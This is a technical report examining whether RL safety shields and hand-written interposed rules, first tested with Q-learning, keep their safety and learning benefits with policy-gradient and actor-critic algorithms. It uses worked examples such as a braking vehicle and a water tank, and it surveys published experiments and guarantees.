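# Whether Safety Shields and Interposed Rules Carry Over from Q-Learning to Other Learning Algorithms

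## What a shield does and what it would mean for one to transfer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more numerical reward. When errors could wreck a robot or injure a bystander, the program needs a safeguard. One kind is a shield, a component outside the learned program that lets only actions satisfying a stated safety rule reach the environment. An interposed rule is similar but looser. It pairs a condition, such as a nearby bend, with a set of recommended actions, such as braking or holding speed, and takes effect when the program chooses an action outside that set.

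In *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested interposed rules only with Q-learning. They left other algorithms to future work, but wrote that they believed the approach "general enough to be used in other deep learning algorithms". This report examines that claim. Those other algorithms include learners that adjust their behaviour directly instead of scoring actions, as Q-learning does, and networks trained on labelled examples or human demonstrations.

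### How the learner works

Picture a vehicle on a straight track, divided into cells, with an obstacle somewhere ahead. The state is whatever describes the situation at one step, here the number of free cells before the obstacle and the current speed in cells per step. The action is to brake, hold or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 before the vehicle moves. After each step a reward arrives, say one point per cell covered. The policy is the learner's way of picking an action in each state, either a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. The learner's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

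G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, can reduce the value of later rewards only slightly. In a worked figure in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, provided the next state depends only on the present state and action.

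Value-based learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Its deep version, DQN, uses a neural network to compute the estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods mainly suit discrete actions, where the learner can pick the best action from a list.

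Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that raises the expected return. Actions that turned out better than usual become more probable. These methods can also handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle.

Actor-critic learning trains a policy, the actor, using a learned value function, the critic, whose estimates guide updates to the policy. Examples include A2C, SAC and TD3. The actor-critic and policy-gradient families overlap. PPO, for example, usually learns a value function too, and Markgraf and colleagues count it as actor-critic.

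The algorithms in these families can also be on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods, such as REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, SAC and TD3, can also learn from past data or from actions chosen in some other way. When a shield replaces an action, the policy did not choose the action that is taken, so the two kinds of method may well react differently to shielding.

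### The safe action set

Suppose the vehicle is moving at speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead. A check of only the next step would allow it to accelerate, hold speed or brake, since even accelerating takes it just 4 cells forward. But if it accelerates, it must then cover at least 3 more cells and then at least 2, for a total of 9, so it crashes on the third step even if it brakes at every step after the first. Holding speed is safe because the vehicle can then brake to a halt after 3 + 2 + 1 cells, with 2 to spare. Braking at once takes only 2 + 1 cells.

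So the safe action set in this state is {brake, hold}. In general it contains the actions after which it is still possible to keep the rule at every later step. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it in two stages. Let Ω* be the largest set of states inside which some policy can remain for ever without a failure. Then

A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow a in s lies in Ω* }

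All the foresight sits in Ω*. Once somebody has worked that set out, the shield need only check at run time whether the next state falls inside it. The least restrictive shield in their sense leaves every action in A_safe(s) alone and changes the rest. (Oh and colleagues reserve the word "shield" for devices built on a finite simplification of the environment, and speak of "safety filters" where states are continuous. The job is the same, and one word will do for both.)

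The overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to compute the set for a finite model by working backwards. The procedure starts with the crash states. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a state already in the set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. In the vehicle example, the first round adds "1 free cell at speed 3", because the vehicle must cover 2 cells even if it brakes. The second round adds "4 free cells at speed 4", which is the state the vehicle reaches by accelerating from the original state.

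Safety over a whole run then follows by induction. If the vehicle starts in a safe state and takes an action from the set, it arrives in another state that has at least one safe action, and the same argument applies at every later step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds that, in practice, a shield works only with the actions it can verify, which may be fewer than the actions that are truly safe. It may therefore reject some safe actions, but it must never allow an unsafe one.

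*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the need for foresight with a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) tests a shield that looks only one step ahead on a simulated robot in a corridor. The robot can push only along its own heading, so it must turn before it can push away from a wall. With SAC as the learner, it crossed the boundary in 26% of episodes, compared with none on a circling task where one step of foresight was enough. Widening the safety margin did not help, because no single step could correct the robot's motion enough.

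An interposed rule requires none of this computation because a person writes it down. This is convenient, but the rule accounts only for the consequences its writer foresaw.

In some environments, every action carries some risk. A shield can then allow an action if the chance of failure within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, which makes its guarantee probabilistic.

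### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they handle an unsafe choice. The vehicle from the earlier example, at speed 3 with 8 free cells, might follow a policy that brakes with probability 0.2, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5.

Masking removes "accelerate" before the policy chooses and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The environment therefore always receives the action the policy proposes. However, the shield must find all, or at least many, of the safe actions in every state, and the learning algorithm must accept a list of them as input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that there are versions of DQN and PPO that accept such a list. Masking can be awkward to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

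Replacement lets the policy choose freely, then swaps any unsafe choice for a safe one. If the substitute is always the emergency action, the vehicle brakes with probability 0.7 and holds with probability 0.3. If the shield draws the substitute at random from the safe actions, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. Replacement needs only one known safe action per state, but the executed action can differ from the proposed one. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which they differ, which is one half in this state.

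Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, so let the vehicle change its speed by any amount from −1 to +1. At a new speed of 3.5, the quickest halt takes 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8 cells, exactly the room available. The safe actions therefore range from −1 to +0.5, and projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Proposals of +0.6, +0.9 and +1 all become +0.5. Markgraf and colleagues use the term action aliasing for cases like this, where several different proposals lead to the same executed action, with the same consequences and reward.

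A second side effect is that the executed action of +0.5 uses up all the slack, so only full braking is safe on the following step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where projection onto the border of the safe set often left the learner with a much smaller safe set at the next step.

### Three senses of transfer

Zhang and colleagues did not say exactly what "general" would mean. If someone puts a shield that worked with Q-learning around PPO, a robot arm, or a language model, at least three different claims about it could each be true or false.

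Safety transfers if the new system still keeps the rule. This seems like the easy part, because the shield tests the action, whichever algorithm produced it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe their guarantees as independent of the learning algorithm, though only "to an extent".

Transfer of learning means that the learner still reaches a good return. Whether it does depends heavily on the algorithm, because the shield changes the experience the algorithm learns from.

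Feasibility transfers if people can still build the shield and run it fast enough. Changing only the learner has little effect on this, because the shield is built from the rule and a model of the environment. Masking is a partial exception, for the reason just given, and so is a move from a short list of actions to a continuous range. Changing the environment can affect feasibility severely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that current methods can handle billions of states and warns that real applications may involve far more. The model must also be accurate. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises the obstacle.

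A shield can keep the little vehicle from crashing but also stop its policy from improving. Suppose the reward now favours a smooth ride, so the best action is to hold speed, a change of 0. The policy currently proposes +0.9, and the shield executes +0.5 instead. When the learner tries +0.85 and then +0.95, the shield still executes +0.5 and the reward stays the same, so the learner gets no evidence that a lower proposal would be better. A proposal below +0.5 would provide that evidence, but small adjustments around +0.9 never reach that far.

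Markgraf and colleagues reproduced the effect for one state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic and then updated the policy's action 50 times. Without a shield, the action moved to the best safe choice. With projection in the environment, the action ended outside the safe set, and projecting it onto that set did not give the best safe action.

Whole training runs can stall in the same way. Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC through a projecting shield on two versions of cart-pole, a standard pole-balancing task, and 4 of 10 runs never learned. Their returns ended between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the others. When a small penalty was added for the shield's corrections, all four learned. This case is less clear-cut than the vehicle, because a learner that has stopped improving is not necessarily safe. In a variant of the set-up, one further run stalled and broke a protected constraint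 in 92% of its episodes.

A shield can also hold a learner back by being too strict. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies among buildings in a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone took a longer route and earned a lower final reward. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5% let it pass between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more than it did with no shield. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme of over-caution as a vehicle "standing still at the side of the road forever".

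Still, a shield does not inevitably reduce return. Oh and colleagues prove that under the least restrictive shield, the best policy a learner can find earns as much as the best safe policy. Their safety guarantee holds for any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their learning guarantee assumes an algorithm that would have converged without the shield, and it covers the eventual result but does not bound how long learning takes.

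## The first results, obtained with Q-learning

Two research groups suggested early on that a safeguard need not depend on the learning algorithm, and both tested the idea almost entirely on Q-learning. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields that a program computes from a formal rule, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed rules that a person writes.

### From a written rule to a shield

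Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres as their running example. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep energy use low, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds.

The first step is to write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". "The tank never runs dry" becomes G(level > 0), and half of the valve requirement becomes

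G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

In words, whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The method accepts only rules of the form "something bad never happens", where any breach shows up after a finite number of steps, so it would not accept "the tank is eventually full".

A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The tank's automaton has six working states, which record whether the valve is open and how recently it moved. Any step that breaks the rule leads to an error state.

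The automaton doesn't describe how water behaves, so the shield also needs a rough model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one per litre. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and the outflow removes between 0 and 1. The model must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real tank might do, but it can leave out energy use because the rule doesn't depend on it.

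The automaton and the abstraction together define a safety game with 602 states: the 6 × 100 combinations, an error state, and a state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. In each round, an imaginary opponent picks any water level the abstraction permits, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. Working backwards from the error state, as in the vehicle example, identifies the states from which the controller can always win. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states.

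When the level is about 3 litres, the shield forbids closing the valve, even if it has been open long enough to be closed. The tank would not run dry for another few seconds, but a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres could drain away. The shield also forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres.

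If the real tank leaks faster than the abstraction allows, the controller wins the game. The shield would then have met its specification, but the tank could still run dry.

### What the learner does with a refused action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses (masking) or replace an unsafe choice afterward. The 2018 conference version keeps only the replacement method.

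When the shield replaces a proposed action, the learner always updates its estimate for the executed action using the reward it received. It can either penalize the refused proposal or credit it with the same reward. Sharing the reward makes sense if the shield always replaces a given proposal with the same safe action, because making that proposal then does lead to that reward. Neither choice makes it safe to remove the shield after training, because a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and a shared reward gives the learner no reason to avoid them.

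The learner can also submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and the learner can update several estimates after one step.

The two versions of the paper cover six environments between them:

| Environment | Learning algorithm | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | Tabular Q-learning | No negative rewards, and a tendency to learn faster |
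| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Tabular Q-learning | No negative rewards; one of four shielded variants found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | DQN | No crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | DQN | No rule broken, learning unchanged |
| Maze resembling *Pac-Man* | Approximate Q-learning | Maze cleared from the first episode |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Best policy reached sooner |

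Tabular Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, while approximate Q-learning computes its estimates from a formula. SARSA is the only algorithm in the table that is not a form of Q-learning. It updates each estimate towards the value of the action it takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. SARSA is therefore on-policy, which gave the claim of independence from the learner slightly broader support than Q-learning alone would have. But SARSA still works by scoring actions, and neither version tested a policy-gradient or actor-critic method.

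On the larger grid, the only variant to find the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and imposed no penalty for refused ones. Variants that submitted one action, or that penalised refused ones, settled on a worse route. Submitting a ranking means updating several estimates at once, which is easy in tabular Q-learning because each action has its own entry in the table. A policy-gradient learner has no such entries, and making one action more probable makes the others less so. The technique that produced the best result therefore has no obvious counterpart in the other families of algorithms.

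In *Seaquest*, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The learner, a deep network, saw only the screen, while the shield received the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The test therefore avoided the problem of reading these facts from images. Alshiekh and colleagues replaced *Seaquest* with the maze in the 2018 version, where they could report that shielding improved learning in every experiment. Neither version mentions repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in learning speed was luck.

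### What "to an extent" means

The safety guarantee does not depend on how the learner works, but Alshiekh and colleagues set conditions for the setup as a whole. The environment must behave like a Markov decision process, someone must have built a conservative abstraction of it, and the learner must take the shield's internal state as an extra input.

In the water tank, the extra input matters for learning because the level alone does not show whether the valve is free to move. A learner that saw only the level would find that "close" at 50 litres sometimes worked and sometimes did not, for no visible reason. The extra input is unnecessary if the rule concerns only the present state, as "never touch a wall" does, and the observation already shows everything the shield uses.

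Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary ones should also converge in this one. If none of the actions the learner ranks is safe, the shield must choose a substitute with fixed probabilities, because otherwise the combined environment would change during training.

This argument shows only that an algorithm keeps a guarantee it already had. Tabular Q-learning has one under standard conditions, but DQN does not, because its network can become unstable even without a shield. The argument therefore doesn't cover the car or *Seaquest* experiments. Their encouraging results are empirical findings about DQN, and they give little reason to expect the same of PPO or SAC.

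### Rule-interposing learning

Zhang and colleagues did without the game and the model of the environment. In their method, which they call rule-interposing learning, they write each rule as a pair (η, δ), the condition and its recommended actions. One of their examples is "if the bird is below a certain height, flap". When several rules apply at once, the permitted actions are those that all of them recommend:

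α(R, t) = the intersection of δ(r) over every rule r in R whose condition holds at step t

Suppose a driving rule for bends recommends {brake, hold} and a rule for a car close behind recommends {hold, accelerate}. Only "hold" remains, because both rules recommend it. If the second rule recommended only {accelerate}, no action would remain, and the method would ignore the whole rule set for that step. That is reasonable for hints about good play, but with safety rules it leaves the learner unprotected whenever two rules conflict in this way. A shield derived from a safety game avoids this gap because the game leaves at least one safe action in every state the shield lets the learner reach.

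The network proposes its highest-scoring action, or occasionally a random one in order to explore. If the proposal lies outside α(R, t), the method replaces it with a random member of that set with probability

P_t = p₀ · γ^t

Here γ is the rate at which the rules fade. The pseudocode also uses γ for the discount factor, but the two values need not be equal.

Safety rules have p₀ = γ = 1, so the method always overrides a violation. Acceleration rules, which are meant to speed up learning, have p₀ = 1 and γ = 0.8 in the experiments, so the probability of an override falls to about 0.11 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 20.

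It is unclear whether t restarts in each episode, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess or ask. The pseudocode counts t from 1 within every episode, but the text describes rules that guide an untrained network and intervene less as it improves, which suggests that t counts steps across all of training. The override probabilities, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, add up to 4. If t restarts, the rules can override about four actions per episode on average, for as long as training lasts. If t runs across all of training, they can override only about four actions in total, which could hardly explain the reported gains.

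Zhang and colleagues tested acceleration rules on three games, comparing DQN with and without them:

| Game | What the rules recommend | Training time saved for a fixed reward | Reward gained in a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | Keep away from the pipes when flying between them | 20.00% | 7.67% |
| Space War | Move towards the nearest enemy plane | 7.93% | 81.82% |
| Breakout | Move the paddle towards the ball | 31.97% | 107.55% |

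The rules helped in all three games, though the size of the benefit depends on the measure. In Space War, they saved only 8% of the training time but raised the reward by 82%. The formal version of the rules also seems to contain a misprint, since the recommended move is left whether the enemy is to the left or the right.

The rules for Space War and Breakout are close to complete strategies. In Space War the plane can only move left or right, so a rule that specifies one direction fully determines its move. A useful third comparison would have been to run the rules alone, without a network. If they scored well, much of the early gain might come from good hand-written play and not from faster learning. Zhang and colleagues do not report that score.

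They also changed the screen size in Space War and trained a new network with the same rules, and the rules helped in a similar way. So the rules can carry over to a closely related game, though the learning algorithm was still DQN.

One experiment tested a safety rule in a grid world. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 600 for falling into a trap, which also ended the game, and it gained 100 for reaching the goal. The only rule forbade it to step into a neighbouring trap. With this rule, the agent never fell into a trap during training, and its early results were much better than those of the learner without it. Looking one step ahead is enough here because the agent has no momentum. The vehicle from the previous section would need a rule that also took account of its speed.

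All these comparisons would be more convincing with repeated runs from different random seeds, because deep reinforcement learning can vary a lot from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues give one number per game and measure, with no indication of spread, and DQN is the only learning algorithm they test. *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a two-page version by the same six authors, repeats the claim of generality and also tests only DQN.

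### What the network learns from an override

In the pseudocode, when a rule overrides the network's proposed action, the replacement overwrites the variable a_t. The program executes a_t and then stores the learning tuple (state, a_t, reward, next state), so the memory contains the executed action but not the one the network proposed. This is directly relevant to whether the method could work with other learning algorithms.

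Q-learning, being off-policy, can use such a record whoever chose the action. The same record can mislead an on-policy learner.

Even in Q-learning, the update is not fully consistent with the rules. The target for each estimate is still

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is now the discount factor and the maximum runs over all actions, including those the rules forbid in s′. Suppose the agent stands beside a trap in the grid world, and its best permitted move is worth 90 points. The network has never tried stepping into the trap, and its estimate for that move happens to be 120. Ignoring discounting, the target for the move that brought the agent here is −1 + 120 = 119, when it should be 89. The 600-point penalty would correct the error, but the safety rule prevents the agent from ever receiving it. Taking the maximum over permitted actions alone would avoid the problem.

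A network trained behind a permanent safety rule may therefore not have learned the rule. Zhang and colleagues observed that some rules became "obsolete" once the networks had learned them, but they do not specify which. This is plausible for acceleration rules, since their influence fades and the agent can then try the alternatives. To find out whether the network has learned the trap rule, somebody would have to switch the rule off and see where the agent goes. The penalty that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest for refused proposals would at least give the network some evidence about forbidden actions.

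### Later uses of the idea

No published study appears to have run the 2019 method, with its fading override, on a different learning algorithm. Several later papers use the name "rule-interposing" for something else, and others use similar rules under different names.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crowdsourced Urban Delivery* (Ahamed, Zou and colleagues, 2020) used rule-interposing to assign 50 delivery requests to 22 part-time couriers. The learner, again DQN, chose among five general types of action, such as moving a request to a different courier's route. The rules governed how the program carried out the chosen type. Priority lists determined which routes to change next, so that the program did not keep changing the same one. After the program separated two stops, a second rule stopped it from putting them back next to each other for the next three actions, unless doing so gave the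 best solution so far. The rules concerned efficiency rather than safety, and they did not overrule the network's choice of action type.

At the end of training, the delivery cost on one example problem was 26.9% higher without the rules. That was the more favourable of two examples, each with one training run with the rules and one without. On 20 new problems, the rules lowered the cost by an average of only 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.85 percentage points. One of these problems improved by 24.1%, and the other 19 improved by an average of about 2.5%. The benefit looks real but small, and for most problems it is far smaller than in the 26.9% example.

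Among methods called "rule-interposing", the closest to a move beyond Q-learning is one for hybrid cars. In *Rule-interposing deep reinforcement learning based energy management strategy*, Lian, Peng and colleagues (2020) used DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, to divide the work between engine and battery. They built in expert knowledge of the battery's characteristics and of the engine settings that burn the least fuel for a given power. Their system learned faster and used less fuel than one without this knowledge. According to *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022), the knowledge helps to set the variable that the learner controls. It thus shapes the available choices before learning begins, whereas the 2019 rules are applied after the network has chosen.

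*Optimal Rule-Interposing Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Management* (2024) also uses DDPG. It works out in advance the most efficient way to share power between two electric motors, so the learner can treat them as one and divide power two ways instead of three. Both car studies suggest that expert knowledge can help an actor-critic learner, but neither tests what happens when a rule rejects the learner's actions.

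Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) came much closer to the original mechanism in *Don't do it*, although they wrote that they had found no earlier method that used symbolic rules directly to block unsafe actions. Their rules describe positions, for example "a car is close and directly above, so do not move up". If the learner proposes an action that breaks a rule, the program picks a random safe one, or any action if none is safe. As in rule-interposing learning, the memory stores the executed action.

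Nikonova and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning and DQN on a road-crossing game of their own and DQN on four Atari games, and found that adding rules made learning safer and faster. In the road-crossing game, an ordinary DQN agent penalized for collisions did no better than the agents with rules. They claimed less generality than Zhang and colleagues did, writing that the method works with "any other off-policy algorithm" as a substitute for the ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the highest-scoring action and sometimes a random one. Even this may be too broad, because SAC and TD3 are off-policy but don't choose actions that way, so the method would need some redesign to fit them.

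*Battlesnake Challenge* (2020) also combines hand-written rules with on-policy learning, through masking. Several snakes compete on a board, and PPO trains each one separately. For two of the rules, the program sets the probability of a forbidden move to zero before the snake chooses. The paper calls its framework "agent-agnostic" and names SAC as another algorithm that would fit, but the experiments use PPO.

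Two more recent papers give reasons for caution. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts rules from the experience of trained agents and uses them to guide later decisions. The paper notes that this "does not work well for on-policy algorithms, like PPO". Poor rules may be part of the reason. In Pac-Man, the PPO agents often ran into dangerous ghosts, and the rules extracted from those agents rarely depended on whether a ghost was dangerous.

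*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a failure with REINFORCE that comes from the algorithm's update. The program derived rules from the agent's own behaviour and used them as masks that permitted only one action. That action then had probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the step contributed nothing to learning. The program also re-derived its rules every 50 episodes from behaviour that the existing rules had already dictated, and it withdrew none of them in eight training runs.

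## Theory: when the safety guarantee holds for any learner

A shield's safety guarantee comes from a short argument about states and actions that does not involve learning. A mask can therefore stop every forbidden action even when it leaves REINFORCE with nothing to learn from.

### The induction argument

Let Ω be a set of non-failure states, each with at least one action whose possible successors all lie in Ω. Let A(s) be the set of such actions in state s. The largest possible Ω is the Ω* of the first section, but a smaller one is enough for safety.

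1. The run starts in a state that belongs to Ω.
2. If the state at step t belongs to Ω, then A(s) contains at least one action. The shield executes an action from A(s), so the state at step t + 1 also belongs to Ω.

Every state of the run therefore belongs to Ω, and none of them is a failure.

The policy enters this argument only as the source of a proposed action, and step 2 holds for every proposal, whether it comes from a table of estimates, a neural network or a coin toss. The argument also doesn't depend on how the policy is updated between steps, so the vehicle would not crash even if it were rewarded for crashing.

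The safety guarantee in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Oh and colleagues, 2026) holds for any reinforcement-learning algorithm because the shield is "external to the RL update rule". Learning takes up one line of the paper's pseudocode, where the user's chosen algorithm updates the policy.

### What the argument assumes

The safety argument depends on the starting state, the model, the sensors, the set of safe actions and how the shield is connected. For example, a vehicle that starts at speed 4 with 4 free cells ahead will crash whatever the shield does.

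The model must be conservative, like the water tank's, and must include rare events. Suppose the vehicle's brakes can fail for one step, but the model omits this. The shield still lets the vehicle hold speed 3 with 8 free cells. If the brakes then fail once, stopping takes 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 cells instead of 6, and the vehicle crashes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shield against bad states remains valid if its model contains every transition that the real environment can make. The model doesn't need the probabilities, since a one-in-a-million transition counts as much as a common one. It may also contain transitions that never happen in reality, though these make the shield somewhat more cautious than necessary.

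The shield must also identify the state, at least roughly. Carr and colleagues track every state consistent with the observations and actions so far, and their shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In fog, for example, the vehicle's sensor might not distinguish 5 free cells ahead from 6. Holding speed 3 requires 6 free cells, so the shield must block that action, even though there may be enough room. An imprecise sensor therefore makes the shield stricter without making it unsafe. The guarantee fails, however, if the sensor reports 6 free cells when there are only 5.

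A shield must always leave at least one action available. The definition that Carr and colleagues use allows a shield against bad states to block every action. That is harmless in a board game that can pause, but a vehicle in motion keeps going when every action is blocked.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that normally allows an action only if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield falls back on allowing those within one percentage point of the safest. It relied mostly on this fallback in a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane. The trained policy had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode, above the shield's 5% risk threshold.

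Finally, every action must pass through the shield before it reaches the environment. Brorholt and colleagues deliberately break this condition. On 5% of steps, their agent explores by taking a random action, even if the shield would block it, so the safety argument doesn't cover those steps. They had good reason to allow this, because a shield with little data cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five tasks.

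### Reaching a goal

Many tasks also require the agent to reach a goal, and whether it does so depends on its policy. Carr and colleagues study rules that require an agent to avoid bad states and eventually reach a goal, with probability 1. Their shield keeps the agent out of dead ends, so that it never loses the chance to reach the goal safely. Every policy that takes only allowed actions avoids the bad states. To reach the goal, the policy must also be fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often.

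To see why, imagine a robot that moves between a hall and a lobby. In the hall, its only action is to walk to the lobby. In the lobby, it can go back to the hall or leave through the exit, which is the goal and earns 10 points. None of these actions is dangerous or leads to a dead end, so the shield never intervenes.

Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at 0, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties in favour of "back". In the lobby it picks "back" and receives no reward, so the new target for that estimate is 0 + γ · 0 = 0. Its estimates are therefore unchanged when it returns to the lobby, and it picks "back" again. The robot stays safe, but it moves between the two rooms forever and never tries the exit.

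If the learner instead picks a random action 10% of the time, it leaves on 5% of its visits to the lobby. The chance that it has not left after 100 visits is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. It will eventually reach the exit with probability 1, though Carr and colleagues point out that their guarantee sets no upper limit on the number of steps.

REINFORCE and PPO usually draw actions from a probability distribution. Such a policy is fair if every allowed action keeps some minimum probability, but training can lower that minimum toward zero. Suppose the probability of leaving on the nth visit to the lobby is 1/(n + 1)². It never reaches zero, yet the robot has a 50% chance of never leaving. After training, people also often make the policy always take its most probable action, which can bring the endless loop back.

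Reaching a goal also requires a more accurate model. Carr and colleagues require the model to contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. An extra transition only makes a shield against bad states more cautious, but it can stop the agent from reaching a goal. For example, if a door can open in the model but not in reality, a robot might wait at it forever.

Guarantees about return depend even more directly on the learner. *RECREG* (2026) considers a shield that makes mistakes about which actions are safe. If these mistakes disappear over time, then under the paper's assumptions Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values for the best safe behaviour. The proof analyses the Q-learning update, so it does not cover PPO or SAC.

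### Small risks add up

If the vehicle's brakes can fail at every step, Ω contains no state in which the vehicle is moving, and the shield keeps it parked. A more useful rule would limit the chance of a crash over a whole run, but checking each action separately does not enforce such a limit.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three stages. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a cautious action with no risk or a bold action that fails 10% of the time. The third stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Let the risk limit for the whole run be 20%.

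Suppose the shield calculates the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. For the bold action in the first stage, it gets

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

which is within the limit, so it allows the action. If the agent survives, the calculation for the second stage is the same and the shield allows the bold action again. An agent that is bold both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Each check assumes caution later and leaves out the risk that the agent has already taken.

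A shield with a short look-ahead can also miss risks. Brorholt and colleagues devised a task in which the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can end badly. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the shield allowed the risky road, and the trained policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode, the same as with no shield. With a look-ahead of at least 100 steps, the chance was 0.0%.

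In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. As the look-ahead grew from 6 steps to 200, the chance of an unsafe episode fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24. The shield gradually keeps the agent from most of the reward in this task, whereas in the road example the agent loses only the reward for taking the risk when the shield looks further ahead.

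### Limiting the risk of a whole run

One solution is to divide the total risk among the steps in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step an allowance and makes the allowances add up to the limit. For a limit of 5% over 1,000 steps, each step could have 0.005%. In an endless run, the allowances could start at 2.5% and halve at each step.

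Before each step, the shield checks what would happen if the learned policy acted once and a trusted backup controller then took over. The learned policy acts if the controller can bring the system back to a known safe region with a chance of failure no greater than that step's allowance. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately. The chance that something ever goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of the allowances. The proof covers any learned policy, but somebody has to supply the backup controller and the safe region.

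*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the agent allocate its risk more flexibly. It adds the remaining risk budget to the state, and the agent chooses a budget for each possible next state. The expected budget after a step may not exceed the budget before it, and each state must receive at least the lowest risk achievable from it, which is 1 for a failure state.

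In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.20. If it is bold in the first stage, the budget b that remains when it survives must satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.20

so b is at most 0.111. In the second stage the cautious action needs a budget of 0.10 and the bold one needs 0.19, so the agent can no longer be bold with certainty. But it can be bold with probability x, provided that

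0.10 + 0.09x ≤ 0.111

This allows x to be as high as 12.3%. If the agent uses the full 12.3%, its risk over the whole run is exactly 20%.

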